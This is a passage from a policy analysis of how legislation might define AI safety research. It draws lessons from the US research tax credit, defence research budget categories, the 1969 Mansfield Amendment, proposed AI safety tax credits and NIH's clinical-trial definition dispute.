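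The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, chose something close to the second reading. The IRS's *Final Research Credit Regs*, published on 3 January 2001, required a company to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in a field of science or engineering. The agencies relied on the history of the 1986 law and on several court decisions that had applied a discovery requirement. They eased the test by generally not counting trade secrets as common knowledge and by accepting a patent as sufficient proof of discovery.

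Businesses argued that the phrase "discovering information" only linked research to its subject matter, and that resolving a company's own uncertainty was enough. Some complained that they would have to "prove a negative" by showing that skilled people elsewhere didn't already know the answer. In a 1999 report on extending the credit, congressional negotiators had urged the Treasury to reconsider the "common knowledge" standard, and had described new information as information that is new to the taxpayer and not freely available to the public.

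The agencies announced a review of the rule after four weeks. That December they proposed new regulations, the IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, which dropped it. They had concluded that Congress wanted to separate technological research from things like advertising and financial products, and had never meant to require a scientific discovery. Under the proposed regulations, research would qualify if the company intended it to remove uncertainty about developing or improving a product. Whether something was uncertain would depend on the information the company had.

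This led one commenter to make the opposite complaint, that a company might claim all its design costs because the right design is never certain at the start of a typical design process. The IRS's final version (2004) therefore put more weight on method. A company must identify the uncertainty, identify at least one alternative that might resolve it, and carry out a process for evaluating the alternatives. A working product doesn't prove that the company took these steps.

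An AI safety law could adopt either approach. A discovery test would stop developers from counting experiments whose answers were already in the literature. But a regulator would have to work out what skilled researchers knew on the day a project began, in a field that changes monthly and where companies keep much of their work private. The test could also discourage replication, which matters in safety research because a safeguard that works on one company's model may fail on another's. The 2004 approach is more practical because an inspector can check whether a project had a question, some options and a trial. However, it would let several developers count the same discovery if each made it in secret.

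### What was missing from failed claims

The method requirement can exclude work that involved testing. In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court denied an Illinois flour company all of the credits it had claimed over two years, about $239,000. One project used heat to make flour with fewer bacteria and cake flour without chlorine. Siemer had heated flour for different times and tested it, but the court found no evidence of a "methodical plan" to form a hypothesis, test it, refine it and test it again.

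Siemer had also milled new varieties of wheat to see which would suit its customers. The court thought Siemer was only finding out what breeders had to offer and wasn't trying to improve a product or process. In another project, Siemer tried to run a milling machine faster than 3,600 revolutions per minute, although the manufacturer's data already included wheat tests at up to 4,500. The court called this closer to mechanical maintenance. A developer that ran a new model through dozens of public safety tests, with no hypothesis and no plan to change anything, would be doing much the same as Siemer did with its wheat.

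A shipbuilder in Indiana had a better argument and still lost. Its parent company claimed the credit for 11 vessels, each the first of its kind that the yard had built. The trial concentrated on two, a tanker and a dry dock. An employee estimated that 87% of production staff's time on the tanker went on items that differed from an earlier tanker. The Seventh Circuit held in *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023) that a ship's newness doesn't measure how much experimentation went into it. Welding a new hull, for example, may be routine work. The judges accepted that work on some parts, such as the redesigned stern notch, might well have qualified. But the company had claimed whole vessels, and its records weren't detailed enough to show which work was experimental.

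Developers could easily make the same kind of claim. If a company trains a large model and uses a new safety method in the final week, both the model and the method are new, but most of the training run isn't safety research.

The uncertainty also has to exist when the work begins. In *George v. Commissioner*, decided in February 2026, the Tax Court allowed part of a poultry producer's claim. Weaver's *Don’t Let Your Research Tax Credits Fly the Coop* reports that the court accepted trials of two products in 2012 but rejected identical trials in 2013, because the first year's success had removed the uncertainty. On that reasoning, a developer couldn't count jailbreak tests that repeated last year's on the same model with the same safeguards. It might be able to count the same tests on a new model, because nobody would know whether the safeguards still worked.

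The court also ruled that the cost of raising chickens for the tests could count in full, according to KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026). The equivalent in AI would be the cost of training a model purely to experiment on. Counting that cost in full seems reasonable for a small model that a team trains to deceive people so that others can try to detect the deception. But a developer might also claim that its next commercial model was trained purely for experiments.

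### Why section 41 can't do the job alone

Suppose the team with the detector now wants to predict when the agent is about to write faulty code, and to use that signal to train an agent that finishes more tasks. The methods, staff and records are the same. The project is now capability research, but it passes all four tests as easily as before, because the team still faces uncertainty, relies on computer science, works on a product and compares alternatives.

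Tax advisers already tell AI companies to expect their work to qualify. Smith (2026), in *R&D Tax Credits for AI and Machine Learning Companies*, writes that machine-learning development meets the criteria "almost by definition". Advisers have a commercial interest in reading the criteria generously, but this reading seems right for most serious work on new models.

A test of method can also encourage companies to rewrite their records. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026), two KPMG advisers ask whether a company whose engineers build software with AI tools could recast its bug reports as logs of failed experiments. They note that there is no guidance or case law yet. A report headed "Bug: Page crashes" might become "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock". The new heading may be fair if the engineer went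 on to compare several designs, but she would have done the same debugging under the old one. A developer could rename a reliability project as a safety project just as easily.

So a safety definition needs a test of aim as well as method. The simplest way to add one would be to keep the rule about uncertainty but require the uncertainty to be about how to detect, prevent or reduce a harm that the law names. Before starting, the company would write down the harm, the open question and the alternatives it planned to try. How much the test excluded would depend on which harms the law named. The detector for false reports would pass if the law named deception by AI systems. The detector for faulty code would fail unless the law also named something as broad as "unreliable AI", in which case nearly any improvement would pass.

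The drafter also has to decide whose purpose counts. Paul Christiano worked on learning from human feedback because he thought it would help with alignment, while his employer also had products to build. A test of the researcher's motives would let a company hire sincere people and count whatever they do, while a test of the company's motives would exclude some sincere work. Section 41 mostly avoids this problem because it tests the company's purpose, and Congress intended the credit for companies that want better products. A safety law would do better to judge each project by its written plan, what the company measured, and what it did with the results.

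### Sole purpose, dominant purpose, or just a purpose

Most projects at a frontier developer have more than one aim, so whether they qualify can depend on the word that comes before "purpose" in the law, and existing laws use several different words there.

| Words in the law | Where they appear | What needs that purpose | What happens to mixed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Developing an AI system or model and putting it into service | A model that also serves customers loses the exemption |
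| "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research" | US copyright exemption for security research | Bypassing a digital lock on software | Any other aim puts the exemption in doubt |
| "for the dominant purpose of supporting core R&D activities" | Australia's research tax incentive | Supporting work that also produces goods or services, among other cases | It counts if supporting research is the main aim |
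| "the principal purpose" | Section 41, on start-ups | Spending on research for a future business | It counts if that is the main aim |
| "for the purpose of discovering information" | Section 41, main definition | The research itself | It can count alongside other aims |

Training a medical chatbot to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing should prevent some dangerous advice and also make the chatbot easier to sell. Under a "sole purpose" rule, the project would not qualify if the company admitted the commercial aim. Hardly any work at a commercial developer would qualify if the rule were applied honestly. A company that left commercial aims out of its records could count far more work than one that was candid about them. Under a safety floor, the rule might also make the required share impossible to reach.

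If the law required only "a purpose" of reducing harm, the whole project would count, and so would many others, because a team could add a sentence about safety to almost any plan. The judges in the shipbuilder's case said that a company may intend both to fulfil a contract and to innovate. Those mixed motives are not a problem under Section 41, because Congress wanted more commercial innovation, but a legislature that sets a safety floor is trying to counterbalance the commercial motive.

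A "dominant purpose" test is in between. Somebody has to weigh the safety aim against the commercial one, and reasonable people will disagree about close cases. But an inspector could look at evidence, such as whether the project's main measure of success was fewer dangerous answers or more subscriptions, and whether the company would have kept a version that was safer but less popular. Australia applies this wording only to some supporting activities, such as those that also produce goods. For core research activities, it requires only "the purpose of generating new knowledge", though they must also meet requirements about method. A safety law could copy that structure by applying a light test to experiments unconnected to a product and the "dominant purpose" test to work on a model that the company sells.

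The EU's wording would be more useful for exempting safety research from a cap on capability research, where the definition has to be strict. The wording applies to a system or model rather than a project. An inspector can check whether a company has put a model to commercial use much more easily than find out why someone trained it. The Act's exemption doesn't distinguish between safety and capability research, so a drafter would have to add that distinction. A suitable rule might exempt a model that the company trains only for safety experiments and never sells, deploys or uses to build other models.

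The word "solely" is risky in a law that protects researchers, because someone who looks for flaws in a chatbot may also want a publication, a prize or a job. A strict prosecutor or an angry company could call any of these a second purpose. The copyright exemption is slightly less strict about what researchers learn, since it requires only that they use it "primarily" to promote security or safety. A protection for AI safety researchers could use "primarily" throughout.

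### A tax credit for AI safety research

The most developed proposal to adapt the research credit is *Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. It argues that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while everyone shares the worst risks. It proposes a special credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included separate, escalating tax penalties.

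Part of the appeal of tax credits is political. In *Catalytic Regulation* (AI Frontiers, April 2026), Arbel argues that they impose no compliance costs, don't slow development, and don't require senators to call for restrictions on American companies. Unlike with a safety floor, companies can choose whether to claim a credit.

The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, describes four kinds of spending that it would reward: training staff in secure AI design, alignment research, testing models against attack, and work on interpretability. The draft proposed starting with "broad but verifiable" categories and refining them later, on the grounds that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

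Defining safety research by subject matter is a reasonable way to start a subsidy, where a loose definition mainly wastes money. But an auditor can verify that a company spent money on alignment without learning whether it made anything safer. Alignment research "to ensure systems behave as intended" could include most of the work of turning a raw model into a product. Staff training isn't research, and testing models against attack can become routine. Section 41's rules on experimentation and ordinary testing would exclude some of this work, so the credit would be stronger if it kept those rules and added a test of purpose.

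According to a summary on Arbel's website (2025), the draft would have the IRS use its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documents and draw on industry benchmarks. Benchmarks need to be used cautiously, because many of those that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked general capability.

A safety credit should also adopt section 41's consistency rule. The ordinary credit pays 20% of the amount by which a company's research spending exceeds a base, which the law derives from its past ratio of research to sales. The company must define research the same way when calculating its past and current spending. Suppose a developer with steady sales has always spent $20 million a year on safety research and $100 million on training with human feedback, and now relabels all of that training as safety research. Without the consistency rule, its safety spending would appear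 to rise from $20 million to $120 million. The base can't be lower than half of current spending, so the credit would be 20% of $60 million, or $12 million. With the rule, its past safety spending would also be counted as $120 million a year, so the developer would get no credit.

### Would advance designation work?

Eyal and Arbel use the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as a model. Companies neglect these drugs because there are too few patients to pay for them, much as they may neglect safety research that mostly benefits other people. The credit covers 25% of the cost of the clinical testing that the Food and Drug Administration requires, according to *Tax credit for orphan drug research*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

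The FDA must designate the drug first. According to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals, the disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or the company must show that it doesn't expect to recover its costs. Only testing between designation and approval qualifies for the credit, as Strike Tax's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reap Significant Tax Benefits* explains. Laboratory work before human trials falls under the ordinary research credit instead.

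Advance designation has an advantage over section 41, under which companies often assemble their claims after the work is over. Siemer's accountants, for example, built its claims partly from interviews and employees' estimates of their time. If a developer had to describe a safety project to an expert agency before spending the money, it would be harder to relabel last year's projects as safety research. The tax authority also wouldn't need to understand technical subjects such as interpretability.

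But the orphan-drug system depends on facts that have no equivalent in AI safety. The number of people with a disease doesn't depend on how a company describes its research, and no comparable number shows that a project is about safety. The FDA also decides which trials a drug needs and when to approve it, so the credit has a fairly clear beginning and end. No US agency does the same for research on deceptive models.

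The second route to designation, for drugs that won't recover their costs, is a closer model for a safety law. A developer could try to show that it didn't expect a project to pay for itself. This test would exclude the chatbot project if better answers were likely to bring in customers. But profit forecasts are easy to manipulate, and a safety method that proved commercially valuable would still have been worth subsidising.

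Medicine has mixed work too, since a drug can treat a rare disease and also sell to millions of people with a common one. A 2017 Senate tax plan proposed limiting the tax credit for rare-disease testing when the drug was already approved for a condition affecting more than 200,000 people. A safety credit could have a similar limit for methods that a developer already uses in a commercial product. Finding a new safety use for an established training method might then earn a smaller credit than inventing a method to detect deception.

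The other difficulty is that AI research changes too quickly for an agency to approve individual experiments. A drug usually keeps the same target through years of trials, while an AI team may change its approach several times in a month. The agency could instead designate a programme for a year or two, such as "methods for detecting false reports by coding agents", and let the team choose the experiments. The legislature would still need to name the harms in the law itself, so that the agency couldn't change the definition of safety.

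Designation on those terms seems workable for a tax credit, because a company can apply for its clearest programmes and leave out the rest. Under a safety floor, the agency would have to rule on everything a large developer wanted to count towards its quota, and the developer would be in breach if the agency fell behind. Designation would also work poorly as a condition for protecting independent researchers, because they often find a dangerous flaw while looking for something else.

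## Testing relevance to a mission, as defence research rules do

A company claiming the research credit has to show what it was trying to find out and how. The US Department of Defense must instead convince Congress that its research serves the armed forces. Its budget rules sort projects by how close they are to something soldiers can use (a stage test), and at times the law has also required a connection to a military purpose (a relevance test). A drafter could use either test for AI safety research, by excluding work that is too close to a commercial product or by requiring a connection to preventing harm.

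### Eight budget categories

The department divides its spending on research, development, testing and evaluation into eight categories, usually known by number. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) quotes the definitions of the first seven from the department's financial regulation. The amounts below are preliminary fiscal 2025 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

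| Code | Name | What it covers | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind" | 2.5 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Study "to understand the means to meet a recognized and specific need" | 6.3 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Developing parts, and "efforts to integrate subsystems and components into system prototypes" for testing | 10.1 |
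| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Trying out prototypes in realistic conditions | 36.0 |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering a system before full production | 24.5 |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep and similar costs | 9.8 |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrading systems that are in use or ready for full production | 51.9 |
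| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Developing, buying and running software | 0.3 |

The definitions of the first three depend on the stage of the work and its intended use, so research on lasers could fall into any of them. Basic research does have to be in a field related to long-term national security needs, but the regulation lists the physical, engineering, environmental and life sciences, which leaves out very little.

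AI research could fit the same scheme. Finding out whether a model's internal activity changes when it is about to lie would be basic research. Using the answer to design a detector for coding agents would be applied research, and updating the detector after release would be operational development. But a project to make coding agents write code faster could go through the same stages, so a stage test can't separate safety research from capability research. At most, it could exclude late product work from a law that already separates the two in some other way.

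Where the law draws the line between stages can also change the totals a great deal. In 2016 the White House budget office adopted a narrower definition of development that leaves out 6.7 and 6.8. Under that definition, the department's research and development spending for 2025 falls from $141 billion to $89 billion, even though the projects are the same. A safety floor would raise the same question of whether to count work on fixing a model that customers already use.

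The department has a rough equivalent of a safety floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defence experts have recommended spending 3% of the department's budget on the first three categories. The share in fiscal 2025 was 2.5%. The target isn't binding, so the department has little reason to reclassify prototypes from 6.4 to 6.3 to reach it. A developer with a legal quota would have a strong reason to reclassify other work as safety research.

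### The 2005 review of basic research

In the early 2000s several groups complained that the department was spending basic research money on other things, and Congress directed it to commission a study. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) drew on interviews with about 140 programme managers and researchers at seven defence organisations and 14 universities. It found no significant drift of 6.1 money into projects typical of 6.2 or 6.3, and questioned the 6.1 label on only a small percentage of the work it examined. This is decent evidence, but the study covered only a sample, included no statistical analysis, and found no comprehensive information on what happened to the money during the budget year.

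The committee did find that, within the basic research category, managers were supporting less open-ended exploration and more work on near-term needs, partly because near-term work was easier to justify. Senior leaders at the Office of Naval Research told the committee that "much if not all" of their basic research would move on to applied programmes. So the department had broadly kept to the definition while doing less of the research that had produced its biggest breakthroughs. A developer could likewise meet a safety floor entirely with the safety research most useful to its next product.

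The committee also thought the definition was poor. If a manager took the words about having no applications "in mind" literally, two scientists could run the same experiment and only one would qualify, because the other had thought of a use for it. Managers sensibly ignored the literal meaning. The committee recommended replacing the phrase with "has the potential for broad, rather than specific, application", which depends on what the results could be used for rather than on what the researcher was thinking. The department's regulation still contained the old phrase in November 2017.

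The same problem would arise if an AI law required safety researchers to have no commercial application in mind.

### Does a stage test work for AI?

The 2005 committee argued that basic research, applied research and development run in parallel rather than in sequence, and that a problem late in testing can send engineers back to fundamental questions. Many of the university researchers it met didn't know whether their funding was 6.1 (basic research) or 6.2 (applied research). But the committee found that managers applied the categories consistently and reasonably. A stage test can therefore still be useful when the stages overlap, at least when an experienced funder applies it to separate grants.

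Software has caused more trouble because the department normally uses different budgets to develop, buy and maintain a system, which suits a ship better than a program that engineers keep changing. Category 6.8, which first appeared in the fiscal 2021 budget request, lets a few pilot programmes pay for all three from one budget. The Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD RDT&E Appropriation Budget Activity* traces the category to a 2019 report by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers.

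It isn't clear that the single budget helped. Bianco and Hujber (2024), in *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)*, studied the department's reports to Congress on the pilots. They couldn't attribute the improvements to the single budget, because most of the programmes had also joined other reforms. The pilots show that the department found the old divisions awkward for software, but they don't show that removing those divisions works better. They also concern buying software rather than AI research.

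The main argument against a stage test for AI is therefore that a single project can fall into several stages at once. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model, one on a list of rules and the other on the same rules with reasons for them, to see which lies less often. The comparison tests a safety method and may also answer a basic question about how models learn. If the second version does well, the company may sell it the following month. The same training run would then belong in at least three of the department's categories.

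Some AI experiments are clearly at an early stage, such as a study of a tiny model that nobody could sell, and a drafter could make it easier for such studies to qualify. But if a safety floor counted only early research, it would exclude many experiments on the models that people use.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War protests, the U.S. Congress tried a strict relevance test. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred spending that year's defence funds on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. Physics Today reported his claim that the Defense Department had spent $400 million in the previous fiscal year on projects unrelated to its mission. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress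 Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) said the law could end most defence grants at Harvard, but predicted that it "probably won't".

GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, which Congress's auditors wrote at Mansfield's request in June 1970, describes how the Defense Department responded. The department told its agencies to obtain a written statement of military relevance for every project and to terminate any project that failed the test. It didn't define a "direct and apparent relationship", and one official told the auditors there shouldn't be any specific criteria.

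| Who reviewed the projects | Basic research projects | Disqualified | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | About 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% |

The immediate savings were tiny. About half of the disqualified projects had money for fiscal 1970, totalling $8.8 million out of $379 million for basic research. Most of that had already gone to the projects or was for the military's own laboratories, and the services cancelled only $2.2 million in planned spending. These figures understate the long-term effect, because the department usually funded projects in instalments over several years. The 72 disqualified Air Force projects with 1970 money, for example, had received nearly $19 million in earlier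 years.

Without criteria, reviewers reading the same words reached very different conclusions. The first two levels of Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but the final number of rejections was 47. The Army's office in Durham, North Carolina, rejected 28 projects with current funding, and Army headquarters reinstated half of them. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance.

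### Rewriting the descriptions

Much of the review consisted of rewriting project descriptions. The Navy had its reviewers sort projects into three groups, including one for projects whose title or stated objectives failed the test but "could be revised" to pass. The Army's Durham office decided almost all its relevance statements needed clarifying and had its scientists rewrite them in plain language. Officials told GAO that nearly any project could seem relevant to a military mission with "the proper phrases".

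ARPA required at least one military application per project and was good at finding wording to meet that requirement. It planned to spend about $9.6 million on a project at two universities to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. A university description of the project's purpose didn't mention the military. In its relevance statement, ARPA suggested that the tools could help to map harbours, keep track of spare parts, and explain why a few fighter pilots shot down so many enemy aircraft. All of this may have been true, but GAO thought the work might belong with the National Science Foundation. ARPA's director said in partial defence that the agency had already reviewed its projects for military value in 1967 and 1968.

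The Air Force had dealt with an earlier relevance rule in much the same way. Under a 1954 executive order, agencies other than the National Science Foundation were to support basic research in areas closely related to their missions. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program* quotes an official history of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research as saying that the office "solved the problem by a skillful exercise in semantics" and carried on as before.

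But the 1969 law also ended serious research. The Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million, and the Navy decided to close its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics. The Navy also ended 14 years of research into preventing tooth decay through diet, because most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. The Army dropped several pure mathematics projects it had supported for at least a decade.

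The Air Force Office of Scientific Research lost 115 projects, a tenth of its total, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense had said that the law merely repeated existing policy. Congress was now watching, every project needed its own justification, and people who didn't run the programmes reviewed the decisions. This review probably mattered, since the Navy's scientific officers generally rejected fewer of their own projects than top management did.

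So it is only partly true that a relevance test changes descriptions rather than research. More than 93% of projects survived, many with new descriptions. But GAO didn't count how many survived only because of the rewording, and plenty must have been useful to the military all along. The National Science Foundation's next budget request included extra money for good projects that the department had dropped, so some of the rejected research may have continued.

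The test also led the Air Force to reject at least one project that few military planners would now call irrelevant. "Automatic English Sentence Analysis" studied how computers might summarise, index and translate ordinary language. Reviewers of AI safety research could easily make the same mistake with basic work on how models represent ideas.

### From "direct" to "potential"

According to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, the House voted in May 1970 to drop the restriction for the following year, after its Armed Services Committee had called the provision "fraught with danger" for research. Mansfield wanted to keep it. That autumn Congress settled on a weaker version, which required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", a phrase that also appears in the amendment notes of the US Code (2020). The relationship no longer had to be direct or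 apparent, the function no longer had to be specific, and the Secretary of Defense's opinion was enough to establish the relationship.

An even looser test applies to research that defence contractors choose for themselves. Under long-standing contracting rules, large contractors can recover some of the cost of this research through the prices they charge the government if the project is of "potential interest" to the department. The rules' examples include better weapons, stronger American industry, and technology with both civilian and military uses. Almost any serious research at an aerospace company would seem to pass this test. That may not matter much to a government that wants its suppliers to innovate in general.

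Under a safety floor, a test that required only a potential relationship to safety would cover nearly everything a frontier developer does. A faster way to train models could free up chips for safety tests, and a model that reasons better might notice more of its own mistakes.

### A relevance statement for safety research

The incentives would also be worse than they were in 1970. A military manager who kept a weak project had less money for others, whereas a developer that persuaded a regulator to count capability research as safety research would need to do less safety research.

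A drafter could borrow from the Air Force, which required each relevance statement to identify the military function, the specific problem, the research, and the effect the research would have on the problem. The written plan for a purpose test would already cover most of this. A drafter could add the last item by asking how the result would change what the developer does. The faster training method would fail if the law required a direct connection, because its only link to safety is that it saves resources. Someone outside the team, and preferably outside the company, should review the statement.

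The drafter could leave room for basic research, such as the study of how a small model adds two numbers, by letting developers meet part of the floor with exploratory work that has no direct connection to a particular harm. Capping that part, perhaps at a tenth of the floor, would limit how much capability research they could pass off as exploration. An exemption from a cap on capability research should probably have no such allowance. A law that protects researchers from prosecution could reasonably use the word "potential", since a broad definition does less damage there.

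## Listing eligible subjects, as research grants do

Whether a project passes a relevance test can depend on how well somebody describes it. A drafter could partly avoid this problem by listing the subjects that qualify, as many grant-makers do. But people can still disagree about what the listed terms mean. US medical research has had several such disputes, one of which lasted more than 11 years.

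### A tax credit with eight eligible areas

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began urging Republicans to include a tax incentive for AI safety in that year's budget reconciliation bill, Axios reported. ARI's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a credit worth 25% of a developer's qualifying spending. To receive it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security required them) and maintain a public policy on managing risks as its models improve. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies about definitions. The credit would expire after ten years.

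The memo describes each of its eight areas in a few words. The last two columns below give examples of other work those descriptions could cover.

| Area | Wording in the memo | Other work that could fit | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance | "oversight frameworks and risk management practices" | Routine legal compliance | Product |
| AI security | "protections against adversarial attacks and unauthorized access" | A better login system | Product |
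| Data privacy | "privacy-preserving methodologies" | Features that banks insist on before they buy | Product |
| Human-AI collaboration | "effective human-AI interaction paradigms" | A chat window that people find easier to use | Product |
| AI safety | "robustness and fail-safe mechanisms" | Making a coding agent finish more tasks without errors | Capability |
| AI alignment | "ensuring AI systems align with human values" | Training a chatbot to give answers that customers prefer | Capability |
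| Transparency | "interpretability and explainability measures" | Studying a model's internal workings to improve its arithmetic | Capability |
| Bias and fairness | "identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes" | Improving speech recognition for accents in a new market | Both |

The alignment and robustness areas would probably waste the most money, because developers already spend heavily on work that fits them. Under the governance area, a company might be able to claim the credit for writing the risk policy it needs to qualify for the credit.

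In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation for ARI, Haykel calls the list "expansive" and changes "bias and fairness" to "fairness", which covers "methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits". A chatbot that answers worse in Swahili than in English fails that standard, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more Swahili. That would help Swahili speakers, but it would also make the model more capable and open up a new market.

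The requirement that spending exceed last year's is meant to stop companies from claiming credits for work they already do. But in Haykel's example, a fictional developer applies the 25% rate to all $40 million of its qualifying spending, not just the increase. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on safety research and $100 million on training with customer feedback. If it relabels another $10 million of that training as safety research each year, it will report $30 million in safety spending in the first year and $120 million in the tenth. It would meet the growth requirement every year and collect $187.5 million in credits over the decade without doing any more safety research. A consistency rule like the one in section 41 would prevent this, but the proposal doesn't include one.

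Haykel's example also treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal rate, the exemption would be worth $2.1 million, while an ordinary credit would cut the company's tax bill by the full $10 million.

The Treasury could fix many of these problems by defining the eight phrases in detail in its regulations. The list would then matter less than the regulations, and companies would have to wait to find out what the phrases meant.

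### What counts as a clinical trial

An agency can also stretch a category well beyond what people expect. In October 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, revised its definition of a clinical trial. NIH (2014) said the revision was "not intended to expand the scope" of the category. The new wording defined a clinical trial as a study that assigned people to one or more interventions "to evaluate the effects of those interventions on health-related biomedical or behavioral outcomes".

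The footnotes made the definition of a clinical trial very broad. Changing someone's surroundings could count as an intervention, and the examples of outcomes included reading comprehension and remembering information. So a psychologist who gave students two versions of a text and tested what they remembered might be running a clinical trial.

The label mattered more after 2016, when NIH announced new requirements for clinical trials. Researchers would have to take special training, apply through separate funding calls, and register their studies and report results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov. BioSpace's *Why Some Scientists Hate NIH’s New Definition Of A Clinical Trial* gives the example of Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT. She studies how the brain responds to faces by scanning volunteers while they do things like look at a photo. Her studies can be relevant to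 conditions such as autism, but they don't test treatments.

Basic scientists at first paid little attention to the definition because they didn't think it applied to them, according to *NIH's Expanding Definition of a Clinical Trial* (2023) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Once they saw how far it reached, more than 3,500 signed an open letter. They generally supported openness about results, but the Cognitive Neuroscience Society objected that the policy would burden researchers and confuse the public about what clinical research was.

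They also objected to how NIH was settling doubtful cases. NIH had published case studies to show what counted, and had more than doubled their number since 2014. COGR's notes, *Meeting with Scientific Societies Regarding Basic Research with Human Subjects*, record complaints that the newer cases were effectively widening the definition. Participants wanted a clearer framework so that a single official, Mike Lauer, would no longer settle disagreements.

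With the 2018 budget, Congress directed NIH to delay enforcing the policy for fundamental research. The Association for Psychological Science's *Congress Stops NIH From Implementing New Clinical Trials Policy* quotes the directive, which also covered NIH's "more expansive interpretation of 'interventions'". NIH could still enforce the policy for projects that would have been clinical trials under the old one.

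NIH responded in July 2018 with a compromise category, which it later named "basic experimental studies involving humans". These studies still counted as clinical trials, but NIH delayed enforcement of the reporting rules and let researchers report in other public databases. NIH's *Delayed Enforcement and Short-Term Flexibilities for Some Requirements Affecting Prospective Basic Science Studies* (2018) defined the category using a definition of basic research from defence regulations, which requires that the research have no applications "in mind". The National Research Council had criticised that definition in 2005.

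The delay was supposed to last until September 2019, but NIH kept extending it, and in July 2025 its *Flexibilities for Registration and Results Reporting of Prospective Basic Experimental Studies* (2025) made the extension indefinite. Six months later, NIH's *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans (BESH) Will No Longer Be Considered Clinical Trials* (2026) removed the studies from the clinical trial category for applications due from 25 May 2026. It also acknowledged that the 2014 revision had in fact expanded that category.

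NIH made this change by reinterpreting "health-related" outcomes to require "the potential for direct advancement of health". Applicants answer four questions about whether their study is a clinical trial. According to NIH's *Implementation of Changes for Basic Experimental Studies with Humans* (2026), the typical answers for a basic experiment used to be yes to all four, but the answer to the last question is now no.

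Unlike the psychologists, who were trying to get out of a category that brought extra work, developers would want their work to qualify because it would bring money or help them meet a quota. They would therefore be unlikely to complain if an agency defined the category too broadly. If a law counted "any test of how a model's outputs affect users", for example, a developer could include a test of whether customers prefer shorter answers. A drafter should therefore try out a definition on routine work it isn't meant to cover. The law could also require the agency to consult outsiders, including people with no money at stake, before it publishes examples that widen the definition.

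### One project or the whole chain

A court case about stem cells depended largely on the meaning of the word "research". Since 1996 Congress has barred NIH, through a budget condition called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, from funding "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". Extracting stem cells destroys the embryo, but the cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and other scientists can use them for years. Under its 2009 guidelines, NIH refused to pay for the extraction but allowed grants for later work on the cells.

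Two scientists sued, arguing that extracting embryonic stem cells was part of any research that used them. The scientists worked only on adult stem cells and so competed for the same grants. A district court thought they would probably win and ordered NIH to stop the funding. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011).

The majority held that "research" could describe either a single project or an extended process. Because the text was ambiguous, the judges accepted NIH's reading as reasonable, though courts no longer owe agencies that kind of deference. The wording supported NIH's reading, because Congress had written about research "in which" embryos "are" destroyed, not research "for which" they "were" destroyed. The judges also thought it odd to treat one extraction as part of hundreds of later projects by different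 scientists. Congress had also renewed the amendment every year, knowing that NIH funded research on the cells.

Judge Karen Henderson accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She argued that research is a systematic inquiry, which means a sequence of steps, and that extracting the cells is the first. She also noted that Congress had banned the "creation" of embryos for research, but had banned the "research" itself where it involved destroying them. To her, this suggested that Congress wanted the second ban to be as complete as possible.

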